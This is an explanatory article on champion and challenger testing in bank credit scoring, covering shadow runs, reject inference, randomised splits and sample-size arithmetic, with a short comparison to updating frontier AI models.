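# Champion and challenger testing for releasing new AI model versions

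## What champion and challenger models are, and why banks use them

Champion and challenger testing is a method for gradually replacing a working decision system. An organisation keeps its current model, the champion, in charge of most cases and gives a candidate model, the challenger, a small share of real decisions. The challenger takes over only if it passes agreed tests. Lenders have used this method since the 1980s, especially for credit cards. Companies that build large AI models face a similar problem with each update, because the old version works and, although the new one looks better in the laboratory, a fault in it could affect millions of people.

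### Scores, cutoffs and strategies

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a loan. To build one, a modeller sorts a sample of past accounts into "good" and "bad" and looks for facts in the original applications and credit files that separated the two groups, such as earlier late payments, existing debt or years in the same job. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, gives typical sample sizes of at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, though its text dates from 2007. The modeller assigns points to each fact, and the points add up to the score. The table of points is called a scorecard. *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* (Poon, 2007) traces the name to the sheets of cardboard on which the first commercial versions came.

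Default means that a borrower fails to repay as agreed. To count defaults, lenders usually use a cutoff of 60 or 90 days past due, according to the 2021 edition of *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States. The FICO score, the best-known American credit score, runs from 300 to 850. It ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind in the next 24 months, with higher numbers for safer borrowers. The score is not itself a probability, and the same score can carry different odds at different lenders, so each bank has to match scores to the default rates in its own records.

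The bank then picks a cutoff, the score below which it declines applicants. Suppose a good account earns the bank $100 and a bad one costs it $1,900. If *p* is the probability of default, lending is profitable on average when 100(1 − *p*) is greater than 1,900*p*, or when *p* is below 5 percent. If the profit on a good account doubles to $200, the break-even point rises to about 9.5 percent, and the bank can accept people it used to turn away without changing its model.

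A model estimates risk, and a decision strategy uses that estimate to set the cutoff, the credit limit, the interest rate, and which borderline cases go to a human underwriter. The 1996 edition of the OCC's *Credit Card Lending* tells examiners that "scoring models do not make credit decisions"; managers make them, by setting cutoffs. FICO sells software for this kind of testing, and its *Adaptive Control* defines the champion as the business rules and the analytic models together, so a challenger can change either part. A bank might try a new scorecard under the old cutoff, or a lower cutoff on the old scorecard. If it changed both at once and losses fell, it could not tell which change was responsible.

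Champion and challenger testing is appropriate where a lender is guessing how customers will behave. When regulation or policy dictates a rule, only one approach can be right and trying alternatives defeats the purpose, as Taylor points out in *How to Get Started with Adaptive Control*, a guest post on FICO's blog.

Two approaches to lending agree about most applicants, so the choice between them depends only on the applicants they would decide differently, called the swap set. The OCC's 2021 handbook gives an example with 2,500 borrowers, spread evenly over 25 combinations of two scores, one from the bank's own scorecard and one from a credit bureau. Using only its own score, with a cutoff of 200, the bank accepts 1,500 borrowers, of whom 5.7 percent fall behind on payments. Using both scores, it can accept the same number and lower that rate to 5.1 percent. These figures are consistent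 with swapping 300 borrowers for 300 others. Three groups with delinquency rates of 10 or 11 percent would be rejected, and three with rates between 6 and 8 percent would be accepted in their place. The decision would be the same for the other 1,900.

### One application, stage by stage

A woman with a short credit history applies for a card. The champion model scores her just below the cutoff. A challenger model, which the bank's analysts built on more recent data, scores her just above it. Whether she gets the card depends on what stage the bank's test has reached.

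The cheapest stage is a replay, in which analysts run past applications through the challenger to see what it would have decided. FICO calls this simulation and, in *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*, recommends it for finding out whether a new strategy deserves a live test. A shadow run uses live applications, but only the champion's decisions take effect. For example, if the champion declines a woman's application and the challenger would have approved it, the bank declines her and records the challenger's decision.

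Neither exercise can show whether she would have repaid, because nobody lent her anything. Modellers instead use reject inference, a set of assumptions about how declined applicants would have behaved. According to the FDIC, they rely on assumptions because lending to people the bank would otherwise reject, just to improve a model, would cost too much. A live split partly addresses this problem. The bank randomly assigns most real applications to the champion and a few to the challenger (under 10 percent, according to FICO), and acts on the assigned model's output. If the woman's application goes to the challenger, she gets her card, and the bank records which model approved her.

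The bank then waits for enough results to draw a valid conclusion, which the OCC estimates may take up to 18 months for a change in credit criteria. If the challenger's borrowers perform well enough, and the people who must approve the change agree, the challenger becomes the new champion. The bank can make the switch in stages. Hudson, writing for motor finance lenders, describes first giving a winning challenger a much larger part of the portfolio and later all of it.

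After promoting a scorecard, the bank continues to check whether new applicants resemble those in the sample used to build it, and whether borrowers default at the predicted rates. A loan's full record can take two or three years to form, so banks also compare early results, at three months, six months and so on, with those of loans in the original sample at the same age.

If the new champion performs poorly, the bank can roll back, which means returning all applications to the previous version. This changes only future decisions. The next applicant is judged by the old cutoff, but the woman who was already approved still has her card, and the bank still carries the risk that she will default. Giving the new model only a small share of applications at first limits the number of bad decisions that a rollback can't undo.

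### Adaptive control and TRIAD

Champion and challenger testing grew up around accounts that were already open. According to Cohen's company history, *Fair, Isaac and Company*, the mathematician William Fair and the engineer Earl Isaac founded their firm in 1956 and released their first scoring system two years later. Poon's later dissertation, *What lenders see*, an independent history of the scorecard, places the invention among the military-inspired methods that American firms adapted to civilian business after the war. Lenders used these early systems for a one-time decision about whether to give someone credit. But a card account stays open for years, and its issuer keeps deciding whether to raise the limit, whether to approve a purchase that exceeds it, and how soon to call about a missed payment.

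Fair, Isaac began selling tools for such decisions in 1978. Lenders call this behaviour scoring, which rates existing customers on how they have used their accounts and made payments. The next step was adaptive control, which Taylor defines as the continual, systematic testing of alternative approaches to a decision. Adaptive control software does this for a whole portfolio. It sorts accounts by behaviour score and other features, applies a treatment to each group, and lets the bank try a different treatment on some accounts while the rest stay with the champion.

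FICO dates its TRIAD system to the mid-1980s. Cohen similarly says the company launched an adaptive control system within two years of 1984. American Banker's *Cards briefs*, reporting a sale of TRIAD to a large Japanese card issuer, put its first use in 1985. It also reported that 120 companies applied the system to 275 million accounts a month. These dates don't establish that FICO invented champion and challenger testing, since direct-mail advertisers had been splitting their mailing lists to compare offers for decades. TRIAD made it possible to do something similar with credit decisions every month and at scale.

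Better software made it practical for banks to test strategies side by side. In the conference debate *This house believes that Credit Scoring methods and applications are stuck in the 1980s* (Hinder, Groom and colleagues, 2017), Groom recalls that lenders hard-coded their early scorecards into their computer systems, so even a minor change meant a major IT project. This made it impractical to run several strategies at once. Later systems let the lender's own analysts change cutoffs, points and policy rules.

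By 1996 the method was common enough for the OCC to explain it to examiners with an example. A bank's champion strategy raises credit limits by 20 percent a year, up to a cap, on 85 percent of eligible accounts. Three challengers, each applied to 5 percent of the accounts, raise limits by 15 percent, 25 percent and 0 percent. If a challenger serves the bank's aims better, say by keeping more customers or increasing the balances on which they pay interest, management may make it the new champion. Only the strategy differs between the groups, so all of them could use the same risk model.

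Large issuers adopted the method more readily than small ones, which the FDIC noted in 2007 might lack the capital or infrastructure for it. That same year, a director at Fair, Isaac, which sells TRIAD, told CU Times, a trade paper for credit unions, that the system had about 300 users and covered about 65 percent of the world's credit card accounts. Lenders also use the method for purposes other than setting credit limits. Experian's *Champion/Challenger collections strategy testing* (2009) describes its use in debt collection, where a lender tries a new approach on a sample of overdue accounts before extending it to all of them.

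Banks test challengers partly because scorecards become less predictive as customers and the economy change. The OCC estimated in 1996 that a scorecard might stay predictive for five to seven years or longer in a stable population, but need redevelopment within two or three where customers were changing quickly, so a lender always has a next model to prepare for. Credit outcomes are also slow to appear. A bank that tested one idea at a time, and waited a year or more for each result, would learn very little in a decade, whereas testing three challengers in parallel gives three results in the time of one test. Challengers can also produce information that the champion cannot. Jennings, writing as FICO's chief research officer in *In a changing market, use decision strategies to learn*, advises lenders to design some challengers mainly to gather data, by treating customers in ways that go beyond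 small adjustments to current practice.

Public evidence on how much money champion and challenger testing makes is thin, and much of it comes from companies that sell software. Navy Federal, the world's largest credit union, told CU Times that it had used TRIAD data to relax a scoring rule for approving purchases. Approvals rose by between 0.5% and 1%, which added $40 million a year in balances. Balances are not profit, and the article doesn't report the losses on that lending or a control group. The case for champion and challenger testing rests more on the logic of randomised experiments than on published returns.

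### A/B tests, canary releases and bandits

Three methods from the software industry resemble champion and challenger testing. An A/B test also assigns cases at random. FICO says A/B tests differ in usually splitting cases evenly and testing simpler things, such as button colours, but these are differences of degree. FICO also claims that an A/B test can compare only two variants, which is wrong, since web companies often run several at once. A canary release sends new software to a small share of servers or users to see whether anything breaks. It detects crashes and delays within minutes or hours, but a version can pass without being any better than the old one. A bandit algorithm keeps moving traffic towards whichever option is doing best, with no fixed shares and often no separate decision to promote one. This works much better for clicks, which arrive in seconds, than for loans that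 take 18 months to go bad.

### What counts as an update to a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A company can change one in at least three ways. It can train the model further, which alters the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. It can write a new system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of each conversation, which changes the answers but not the weights. It can also change the serving software, which runs the model on the company's chips and selects each successive piece of text. New serving software can change the answers even when the engineers meant only to make the model faster. All three changes count as updates because they can affect what a user receives, and companies often make them without changing the product name. In a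 bank's terms, further training produces a new model, while a new system prompt is closer to a new strategy.

The comparison with banking becomes harder when someone has to judge which version did better. A bank's records show whether a borrower repaid. Even so, Taylor regards agreeing on the measure of success, and the period over which to judge it, as perhaps the most problematic step for a lender, who may care about profit, keeping customers, or both. A frontier model may debug a program for one person, explain a diagnosis to another and talk with a third about a divorce. No single later event, like a default, shows whether each of these conversations went badly, and a user who received a bad answer may never find out. AI developers can fairly easily adopt the bank's practices of keeping the old version ready and exposing few people to the new one at first, but it is much less clear that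 a method built around one measurable outcome can safeguard such open-ended behaviour.

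## Running both models while only the champion decides

A bank can learn a lot about a challenger without exposing customers to its mistakes, either by replaying past applications through it or by running it in shadow on live ones. Some lending software offers both. LendingMetrics' *technology led testing is crucial for modern credit policies* describes "passive engines" that run beside the live one, and a separate module that reruns historical data with the new logic.

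### Replaying past applications

A replay needs a file of old applications and their outcomes. *Selling a Credit Score*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes how banks run one when they consider buying a score from an outside vendor. The bank freezes a copy of its records, removes the names, and sends the vendor the inputs without the outcomes. The vendor scores every application, and the bank then matches the scores to the repayment records. The chapter recommends at least 50,000 applications and 2,500 defaults. If the bank counts defaults over 12 months, the newest application should be about 18 months old, to leave time for late reports and corrections.

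Each input must have the value it had on the day of the application. Suppose a borrower loses her job after getting a loan, and the bank's database overwrites her "current employer". A challenger that uses the new entry will seem to predict her default, but it is using information from after the decision, which modellers call leakage. Differences in record-keeping can also mislead. *Hidden Tails* (2026) describes one in the public files of Lending Club, an American online lender. The credit department may have reduced the amount recorded for an issued loan, but the amount recorded for a rejected application is the full amount requested.

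Both models also need to be tested under the same conditions. *PDx* (2025), which describes a model-updating system for digital lending, compares the champion with its challengers every month on the same batch of recent loans, from a later period than the training data. A champion usually works together with fraud checks and other policies that reject some people whatever their score, and *Selling a Credit Score* advises keeping those rules the same for both models.

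### A shadow run, step by step

When an application arrives, the bank's system collects the inputs, including a credit report, and stores a copy with the time and a reference number. Both models score that copy. The champion's score goes to the decision rules, and the applicant gets an answer. The challenger's score goes only into a log. For each application, the log should hold the inputs, the version of each model, both scores, the decision each score would produce, the response times and any errors. It should also hold the final decision, because an underwriter may have overruled the champion.

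The two models don't have to run at the same time. DataRobot's *Introducing MLOps Champion/Challenger Models* describes a commercial product in which the champion answers every request and the software later runs the same requests through the challengers. This works if the challengers receive the stored inputs. If the system fetched a new credit report a week later, for example, a payment recorded in the meantime could change the challenger's score, and analysts couldn't tell whether a disagreement came from the models or from the data.

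A bank can also shadow a model that it can't yet use for decisions. In a training example from Pega, another software company, a data scientist in financial services copies the live model and adds new inputs that the governance team hasn't approved. He can measure whether the inputs improve the copy's predictions while customers still get the live model's decisions.

*Selling a Credit Score* gives 30 to 90 days as the usual length of a shadow run before a bank adopts a vendor's score. That is long enough to compare the models' outputs, but far too short to see which loans default. To compare how well the models predict default, the bank has to keep the log and return to it a year or more later, or rely on a replay.

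### Comparisons that need no repayment records

The approval rate is the share of applicants a model would accept at a given cutoff. Analysts often choose the challenger's cutoff so that both models have the same approval rate, since a model can lower its default rate by approving fewer people. Response time also matters because an applicant or a shop may be waiting for the answer. Siemens' *Credit Scoring Series Part Nine* describes how banks can test response times under simulated peak load before a model goes into production. A shadow run also tests the model on real traffic, which includes missing fields and sudden bursts.

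Score drift is a change over time in how a model's scores are distributed. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. Analysts divide the scores into bands and calculate (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) for each one, where *e* is the share of people in that band in the original sample and *a* is the share now. The PSI is the sum of the results. If five bands each held 20 percent of applicants, and now hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, the PSI is about 0.14. *Selling a Credit Score* suggests a limit of 0.2 when a bank compares its own applicants with those the vendor used to build the score. A high PSI means that the model is now scoring a different mix of people, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

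Banks also check results by customer group. The adverse impact ratio divides one group's approval rate by that of the most favoured group. If a challenger would approve 48 percent of one group and 64 percent of another, the ratio is 0.75, below the 0.8 that reviewers often use as a warning line. Other fairness measures need repayment records. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), which compares models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender, includes the equal-opportunity difference, the gap between groups in how often a model approves people who would repay. A bank can calculate this only if it knows who would repay, including among the people it declined.

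### Comparisons that do need them

The most common measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random ranking would give 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The Gini coefficient is twice the AUC minus one, so an AUC of 0.80 is a Gini of 0.60. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic is the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers whom the model would reject.

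Because both models score the same people, analysts should use a paired test, which accounts for an unusual batch of borrowers affecting both results. *Selling a Credit Score* suggests requiring an AUC gain of at least 0.02 that passes such a test. Even that gain may be worthless if it comes from ranking very safe or very risky applicants better, because the bank would make the same decisions about them. The bank needs better ranking near the cutoff, where it can change decisions.

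AUC also ignores whether the predicted probabilities are right. If a model doubled all its estimates, from 2 percent to 4 percent and from 5 to 10, its ranking of borrowers would not change. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match actual ones. If a model is well calibrated, about 5 percent of the borrowers it gives a 5 percent chance of default do default. Analysts can measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups borrowers by predicted risk and averages the gaps between predicted and actual default rates, weighted by group size. The textbook's suggested limit of 0.03, or three percentage points, looks loose for a lender that breaks even at a default rate of 5 percent. The Brier score, which reflects both ranking and calibration, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0.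 Lower scores are better.

The bank can sometimes get some warning before borrowers default by comparing a model's scores with another source, such as a credit bureau's score. The FDIC calls this benchmarking, and cautions that a difference doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong, since the benchmark is also a prediction.

### The half of the swap set with no outcomes

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and the champion and challenger would each approve 7,000. They agree on 6,400 approvals and 2,400 rejections. The swap set is the remaining 1,200 people: 600 whom only the champion approves, and 600 whom only the challenger would approve. After a year, 54 of the 600 whom only the champion approved, or 9 percent, have defaulted. The other 600 were not given loans, so they have no repayment record.

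Both models approve the same 6,400 applicants, so the challenger is better on risk only if fewer than 54 of the 600 it alone approves would have defaulted. If the shared loans default at 4 percent, the champion's overall rate is 4.4 percent. The challenger's would be 4.1 percent if its 600 defaulted at 5 percent, and 4.9 percent if they defaulted at 15 percent. The records don't show how many of the 600 would have defaulted, so without further assumptions the challenger's overall rate could be anywhere from 3.7 to 12.2 percent. The challenger's own prediction for these applicants isn't enough to determine the rate, because its developers trained it on loans the bank had made, few of which went to similar people.

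The known half is still useful. In the earlier example, where the bank earns $100 on a good account and loses $1,900 on a bad one, the champion's 600 would lose it $48,000. The bank could stop making those loans without knowing anything about the other 600. So a replay can test a challenger that would only tighten the current policy, because everyone it would approve already has a loan. A challenger that would lend to new people is much harder to judge.

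This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), a paper on automated trading, dates the problem's formal statement to 2017. The researchers who formalised it used disagreement between decision-makers. If a lenient loan officer approves people whom a strict one would decline, the lenient officer's loans give some idea of whether those people would have repaid the strict one. A bank that applies a single champion and cutoff to everyone has no such disagreement to use.

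Most of the data can be missing. In *Hidden Tails*, 337,277 of the 390,644 Lending Club applications from 2012, or 86 percent, were rejected.

### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Lenders use reject inference to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. The simplest method labels every rejected applicant as bad. Another scores them with a model built on accepted borrowers and labels those above a certain level of risk as bad. Parcelling divides rejected applicants into score bands and randomly labels a share of each band as bad, often a larger share than among accepted borrowers with similar scores. Reweighting leaves rejected applicants unlabelled and gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them. Heckman-style models, named after the economist James Heckman, estimate the chances of approval and default together to allow for unrecorded factors that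 affect both.

The choice of assumption can decide which model wins, and the shadow log doesn't show which assumption is right. Suppose accepted borrowers with scores like those of the challenger's 600 defaulted at 8 percent. At that rate, 48 of the rejected people would have defaulted, and the challenger wins. The champion wins if the rejected people are assumed to be 1.3 times as risky, which gives about 62 defaults.

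Some checks on rejected applicants are circular because they show only that the model agrees with the earlier decisions. *AI-BAAM* (2025), on a scoring system for small Malaysian businesses, reports scoring 264 rejected applicants with a model built on approved ones. The model rated none of them low risk. The paper treats this as evidence that the rejections were sound and the model could be extended to new groups, but no one observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid.

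Reject inference can do better than ignoring the problem. FICO's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* uses credit bureau data and a simulated approval process to compare approved borrowers with all applicants. Default rates were much lower among the approved, and some of the usual warning signs had weakened or even reversed. FICO's own reject inference, done without seeing the actual rates, came much closer to them. However, FICO sells scoring services, and this is a single case study. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), a credit scoring conference abstract, some specialists expect moderate gains from the method, while others attribute any benefit to chance.

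### Testing the estimates against real outcomes

To find out whether reject inference works, researchers need repayment records for people a lender would normally decline. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used such records from Monedo, a company that made small consumer loans in Spain and where several of the researchers had worked. The data covered 39,579 applications that Monedo had accepted after scoring and 18,047 that it had rejected. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applicants at random, regardless of their scores. Of the borrowers accepted in the normal way, 39 percent went at least three months without paying, compared with 66 percent in the random sample.

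The researchers built scorecards from the accepted loans, estimated their performance in several ways, and compared each estimate with the result on the random sample. Estimates of AUC based only on accepted borrowers had a typical error of 0.123. A second method, which they call Bayesian evaluation, reduced this to 0.011. It starts with an estimated probability of default for each rejected applicant, usually from the lender's existing scores. A computer then draws a random outcome from each probability, calculates the AUC for accepted and rejected people together, and repeats the process until the average settles. The method also reduced the typical error in estimating the share of bad loans a scorecard would approve, from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

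An error of 0.123 is very large in this setting. In the researchers' comparison of training methods, the AUC on the random sample was 0.798 for a scorecard that ignored rejected applicants and 0.817 for their best reject inference method, which labels only a carefully chosen part of the rejected group. The error from testing on accepted loans was more than six times that difference. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) also found almost no relationship between how models ranked on accepted loans and how they ranked on a sample that included people the lender would have rejected. The rank correlation was 0.013, where 1 would mean the same order. An error that affected all models equally would matter less, because it would preserve their order. These models were versions of one algorithm with different settings, and may have been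 too similar to rank reliably. Even so, the result gives little support for choosing a challenger by its AUC on the champion's approved loans.

The 2024 study also included a simulation, in which the researchers knew every applicant's true outcome. A lender repeatedly approved applicants, saw outcomes only for those it had approved, and retrained its model. Tests on accepted borrowers estimated the share of bad loans at 1.4 percent, but the true share among the new applicants the scorecard would approve was about 21 percent. Bayesian evaluation cut the typical error from about 20 percentage points to 9, which is still large enough to badly mislead a lender.

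Reject inference helped less with training scorecards than with evaluating them. Labelling all rejected applicants as bad lowered the AUC to 0.668, well below the result of ignoring them, and only four of nine correction methods had a better average rank than doing nothing. The best method reduced the share of bad loans among those the scorecard would approve from 23.9 to 22.1 percent. The researchers calculated that better training raised profit by up to about 2 cents per dollar lent, and better evaluation by up to about 6 cents. These estimates are based on one lender with very high default rates and on assumed loan sizes and interest rates, so a bank with safer customers might gain much less.

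Bayesian evaluation can also favor the champion when a bank is choosing between two models. If it uses the champion's scores to fill in outcomes for rejected applicants, those outcomes will tend to agree with the champion. The evaluation would then penalize the challenger for approving people the champion scored as risky, even if they would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues tested how well the method estimates the performance of a given scorecard, which is easier than determining which of two scorecards is right when they disagree.

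Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, followed lenders' models through repeated retraining on three real datasets. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, rose while recall, the share of defaulters the model catches, collapsed. A bank that tracked only accuracy would have thought its model was improving. They propose approving a small fraction of the applicants the model would reject, to see whether they repay. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, criticise "blind extrapolation" from accepted to rejected applicants, and instead guess outcomes only for the rejected applicants who most resemble known cases. That makes each guess safer but leaves out the unusual applicants about whom the bank knows least.

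### Why the data cannot check the assumptions

Most reject inference methods assume that an approved applicant and a declined applicant with the same recorded details are equally likely to default. Statisticians call this "missing at random". The assumption is plausible when a computer makes every decision from recorded data. It fails if a loan officer declined an applicant because of something that never entered the file, such as an evasive answer on the phone. The bank can't check the assumption by comparing how the two applicants repaid, because it lent to only one of them.

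Methods that drop this assumption need a different one. One approach uses a shadow variable (unrelated to shadow runs), which is a fact about applicants that helps to predict repayment but has no separate influence on approval once the other recorded details and the repayment outcome are taken into account. If such a fact exists, comparing it between accepted and rejected applicants gives some information about the missing outcomes.

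In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) checked whether a study he had co-written in 2013 had really found a shadow variable. A German bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The original study used the number of months at the current address because it seemed to have no effect on approval, but Bücker found that it had almost no power to predict repayment either. The study had estimated that the odds of approval were 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one with the same recorded details. His reanalysis gives an approximate 95 percent range of 1.6 to 630,000 for that figure, so the bank's loan officers may have had almost no insight beyond the recorded details, or they may have been almost infallible.

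He then checked all 13 characteristics on file and found no usable shadow variable. He also found none among six characteristics in more than 1.8 million Lending Club applications from 2014. Bücker gives a mathematical reason. A lender that builds the best scorecard it can will use any recorded fact that helps predict default, and that fact will then affect who gets approved. The facts that could reveal the missing outcomes therefore fail the test. A shadow variable could still exist if it predicted repayment in a way the lender's scorecard couldn't represent, but a good scorecard leaves few such variables.

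A bank can instead ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to change its conclusions. Bücker did this for nine effects that seemed to matter among the German bank's existing customers, such as those of age and of particular occupations and credit bureau classes. He allowed a good applicant to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be approved as a bad one with identical records. With that allowance and ordinary sampling error, he could be confident of the direction of only one effect, that of the lowest credit bureau class. The bank still has to decide how large an error in the assumption is realistic.

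### What a shadow run can settle

Shadow runs are good at finding production faults. A common one is training-serving skew, in which the live system prepares inputs differently from the development system. *Harbormaster* (2026), about software that looks for unusual ship movements, describes a drill with such a fault planted in it. The candidate passed its test on stored data with a perfect AUC. In the shadow comparison, its scores differed from the champion's by 0.61 on average, against a limit of 0.05, and the system rejected it. The designers had arranged for the candidate to pass the earlier test, so the drill shows how a shadow run can catch such a fault but not how often it would. A credit challenger is supposed to disagree with the champion sometimes, so a bank also needs to check that the challenger's live scores match the scores its developers get from the same stored inputs.

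A shadow run can also show whether this month's applicants differ from those in the development sample, and where the two models disagree most. If the challenger would approve many people with no credit history, analysts can examine those cases before lending to them. They may find a broken data feed, or a group worth testing with real loans.

A shadow run cannot show whether those loans would be repaid, because a person cannot default on a loan that the bank never made. Similarly, if a challenger would have doubled a customer's credit limit, the log records the recommendation, but the customer's spending still reflects the old limit. Shadow runs outside lending can sometimes measure outcomes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicted who would become homeless. Officials chose whom to help with rent as usual, while researchers recorded the model's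 list of the 100 people most at risk. Over the following year, 22 of them used homelessness services. The researchers could count them because people can become homeless whether or not a programme selects them, although rent payments to 12 people on the list may have prevented some cases.

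## Splitting live decisions between the two models

The bank can find out whether the extra borrowers the challenger would approve will repay only by lending to some of them. A live split assigns customers to the two models at random, so the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. If their results later differ by more than chance would explain, the models are the likely cause.

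### Assigning customers

The simplest method is to draw a random number for each application, as in the 90/10 split that GDS Link's *How Champion Challenger Testing Prevents Portfolio Spikes* describes for lenders. If someone applies twice, however, the second draw may send her to the other model. A declined applicant could keep reapplying until she reached the more lenient one. If she defaulted after both models had set her credit limit at different times, the bank couldn't tell which was responsible. Burning Cost, which publishes open-source software for insurance pricing, warns that insurers who draw a new number for each quote can't tell afterwards which model priced a given renewal.

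A hash function solves this by turning any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Burning Cost's software joins the policy number to the name of the experiment, applies a standard hash function, and reduces the result to a number from 0 to 99. If the challenger's share is 10 percent, customers with numbers from 0 to 9 go to the challenger. The software keeps no list of assignments, and an auditor can recompute any of them. Including the experiment's name reshuffles customers for each new test, so the same people don't always get the challenger.

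DecisionRules, another software company, offers to split decisions by a hash of either the application number or the client number. The client number is safer for a lender, because a repeat application would get a new application number and possibly a different model.

Assigning whole branches or card types to each model would be easier, but their customers already differ. Brinkmann (2022), in *The What, Why, and How of A/B Testing in Machine Learning*, gives the example of sending gold-card customers to one model and platinum customers to another, which may suit a slow rollout but not a comparison. Brinkmann also suggests an A/A test, in which both groups get the same model. A large difference between the groups would suggest a fault in the routing or the records. Another easy check is to count the customers in each group. If the challenger's share is 10 percent of 100,000 customers, it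 should get about 10,000. A count of 9,500 would be more than five standard deviations too low, so the bank should look for a fault.

### Where the split happens and what the bank records

The split usually belongs after checks that apply to everyone, such as identity and fraud checks, and just before the step where the bank wants to compare the models. FICO puts it in the decision service, the software that returns decisions to the bank's other systems. DigiFi's *Product Update* describes it as one action in a lender's automated workflow. Either way, branches and call centres can work as usual, and staff who don't know which model made a decision can't treat the groups differently.

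Besides what it logs in a shadow run, the bank should record the customer number, the experiment, the assigned group and the terms offered. Later it records whether the customer took the offer and adds each payment. If an underwriter overrules the model, the analysis should keep that customer in her original group. Underwriters choose whom to overrule, so removing those cases would make the groups less alike.

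The comparison also depends on which customers accept each model's offers. The FDIC's *Glossary* defines adverse selection as a disproportionate number of potentially bad risks responding to an offer. If the challenger charges more, safe customers may borrow elsewhere and leave it with riskier ones. Burning Cost treats this as a bias in the comparison, but it is also a real effect of using the challenger. Comparing the models on profit per applicant, including applicants who declined the offer, accounts for this effect.

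### How a small share limits losses

In an example from FICO, a bank tests a credit-limit offer on 10 percent of customers and a collections strategy on another 10 percent, while the champion handles the remaining 80 percent. Each test's share is slightly above FICO's advice of under 10 percent and twice the 5 percent in the OCC's 1996 example. These shares come more from habit than from calculation, and Burning Cost complains that teams usually choose 10 percent "because it sounds reasonable".

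Suppose a bank opens 10,000 accounts a month, and 6 percent of the challenger's borrowers default, compared with 4 percent of the champion's. If a good account earns $100 and a bad one loses $1,900, as in the earlier example, each extra default costs the bank $2,000. Giving the challenger a 10 percent share would lead to 20 extra defaults from each month's accounts, at a cost of $40,000. An equal split would cost $200,000, and replacing the champion outright would cost $400,000.

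Capping the challenger's share of accounts only partly limits the money at risk. If the challenger handles 10 percent of accounts and sets credit limits twice as high as the champion's, its accounts will hold about 18 percent of the credit. The bank may therefore want a separate cap on the total credit the challenger can approve.

### How many accounts the test needs

Suppose the champion's borrowers default at 4.0 percent, and the bank wants to detect a challenger that lowers this to 3.5 percent. By convention, it accepts a 5 percent chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none, which statisticians call a two-sided 5 percent test. It also wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, called 80 percent power. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions*, an online calculator, uses this formula for groups of unequal size:

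*n* = [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*k* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] × [(*a* + *b*)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)]²

Here *n* is the number of challenger accounts, *p*₁ is the champion's default rate, *p*₂ is the challenger's, and *k* is the number of champion accounts for each challenger account. The values *a* and *b* come from the normal distribution. *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, lists *a* as 1.960 for a two-sided 5 percent test and *b* as 0.842 for 80 percent power.

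In a 90/10 split, *k* is 9. The first bracket is 0.0384/9 + 0.0338, or about 0.0380. The second is 2.802/0.005, which squared is about 314,000. Multiplying the two gives about 11,900 challenger accounts. With nine times as many champion accounts, the test needs about 119,000 accounts in all.

The table compares three splits for a bank that opens 10,000 accounts a month and counts defaults over 12 months.

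| Split | Challenger accounts | All accounts | Months to open them | Months until the last result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 22,700 | 45,300 | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| 90/10 | 11,900 | 119,400 | 12 | 24 |
| 95/5 | 11,200 | 224,800 | 22.5 | 34.5 |

The 95/5 split takes almost twice as long as the 90/10 split to reach the required sample, yet exposes only 6 percent fewer customers to the challenger in total. It does limit the damage from a fault that shows up quickly, because after three months the bank has opened 1,500 accounts under the challenger, compared with 3,000 at 90/10 and 15,000 in an equal split. A bank could start at 5 percent to catch serious faults, then raise the share to get a result sooner.

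Brinkmann advises that the challenger in a 90/10 test needs as many cases as it would in an equal split, which is more cautious than necessary. Because the large champion group gives a precise estimate of the champion's default rate, the challenger needs only 11,900 accounts, not the 22,700 required in an equal split. Brinkmann also says that detecting half the difference takes four times the sample. This is roughly right, since a 90/10 test needs about 50,700 challenger accounts to distinguish a default rate of 3.75 percent from one of 4.0 percent.

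The bank can learn which model is better much faster if it keeps scoring every applicant with both models and compares only the loans on which they disagree. Both models would have approved most of the loans in either group, so those loans add little evidence. In the earlier swap-set example, the champion's overall default rate was 4.4 percent, and the challenger's would be 4.1 percent if the loans it alone approved defaulted at 5 percent. To detect that gap with a 90/10 split, the bank would need about 29,000 challenger loans and 419,000 applicants. If it compared only the loans that the champion alone approved, which default at 9 percent, with those that the challenger alone approved, it would need about 280 challenger loans and 46,000 applicants. This method works only if the models differ in whom they approve and nothing else. If the challenger also changes credit limits or interest rates,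 the bank has to compare the shared approvals too.

### Waiting for defaults

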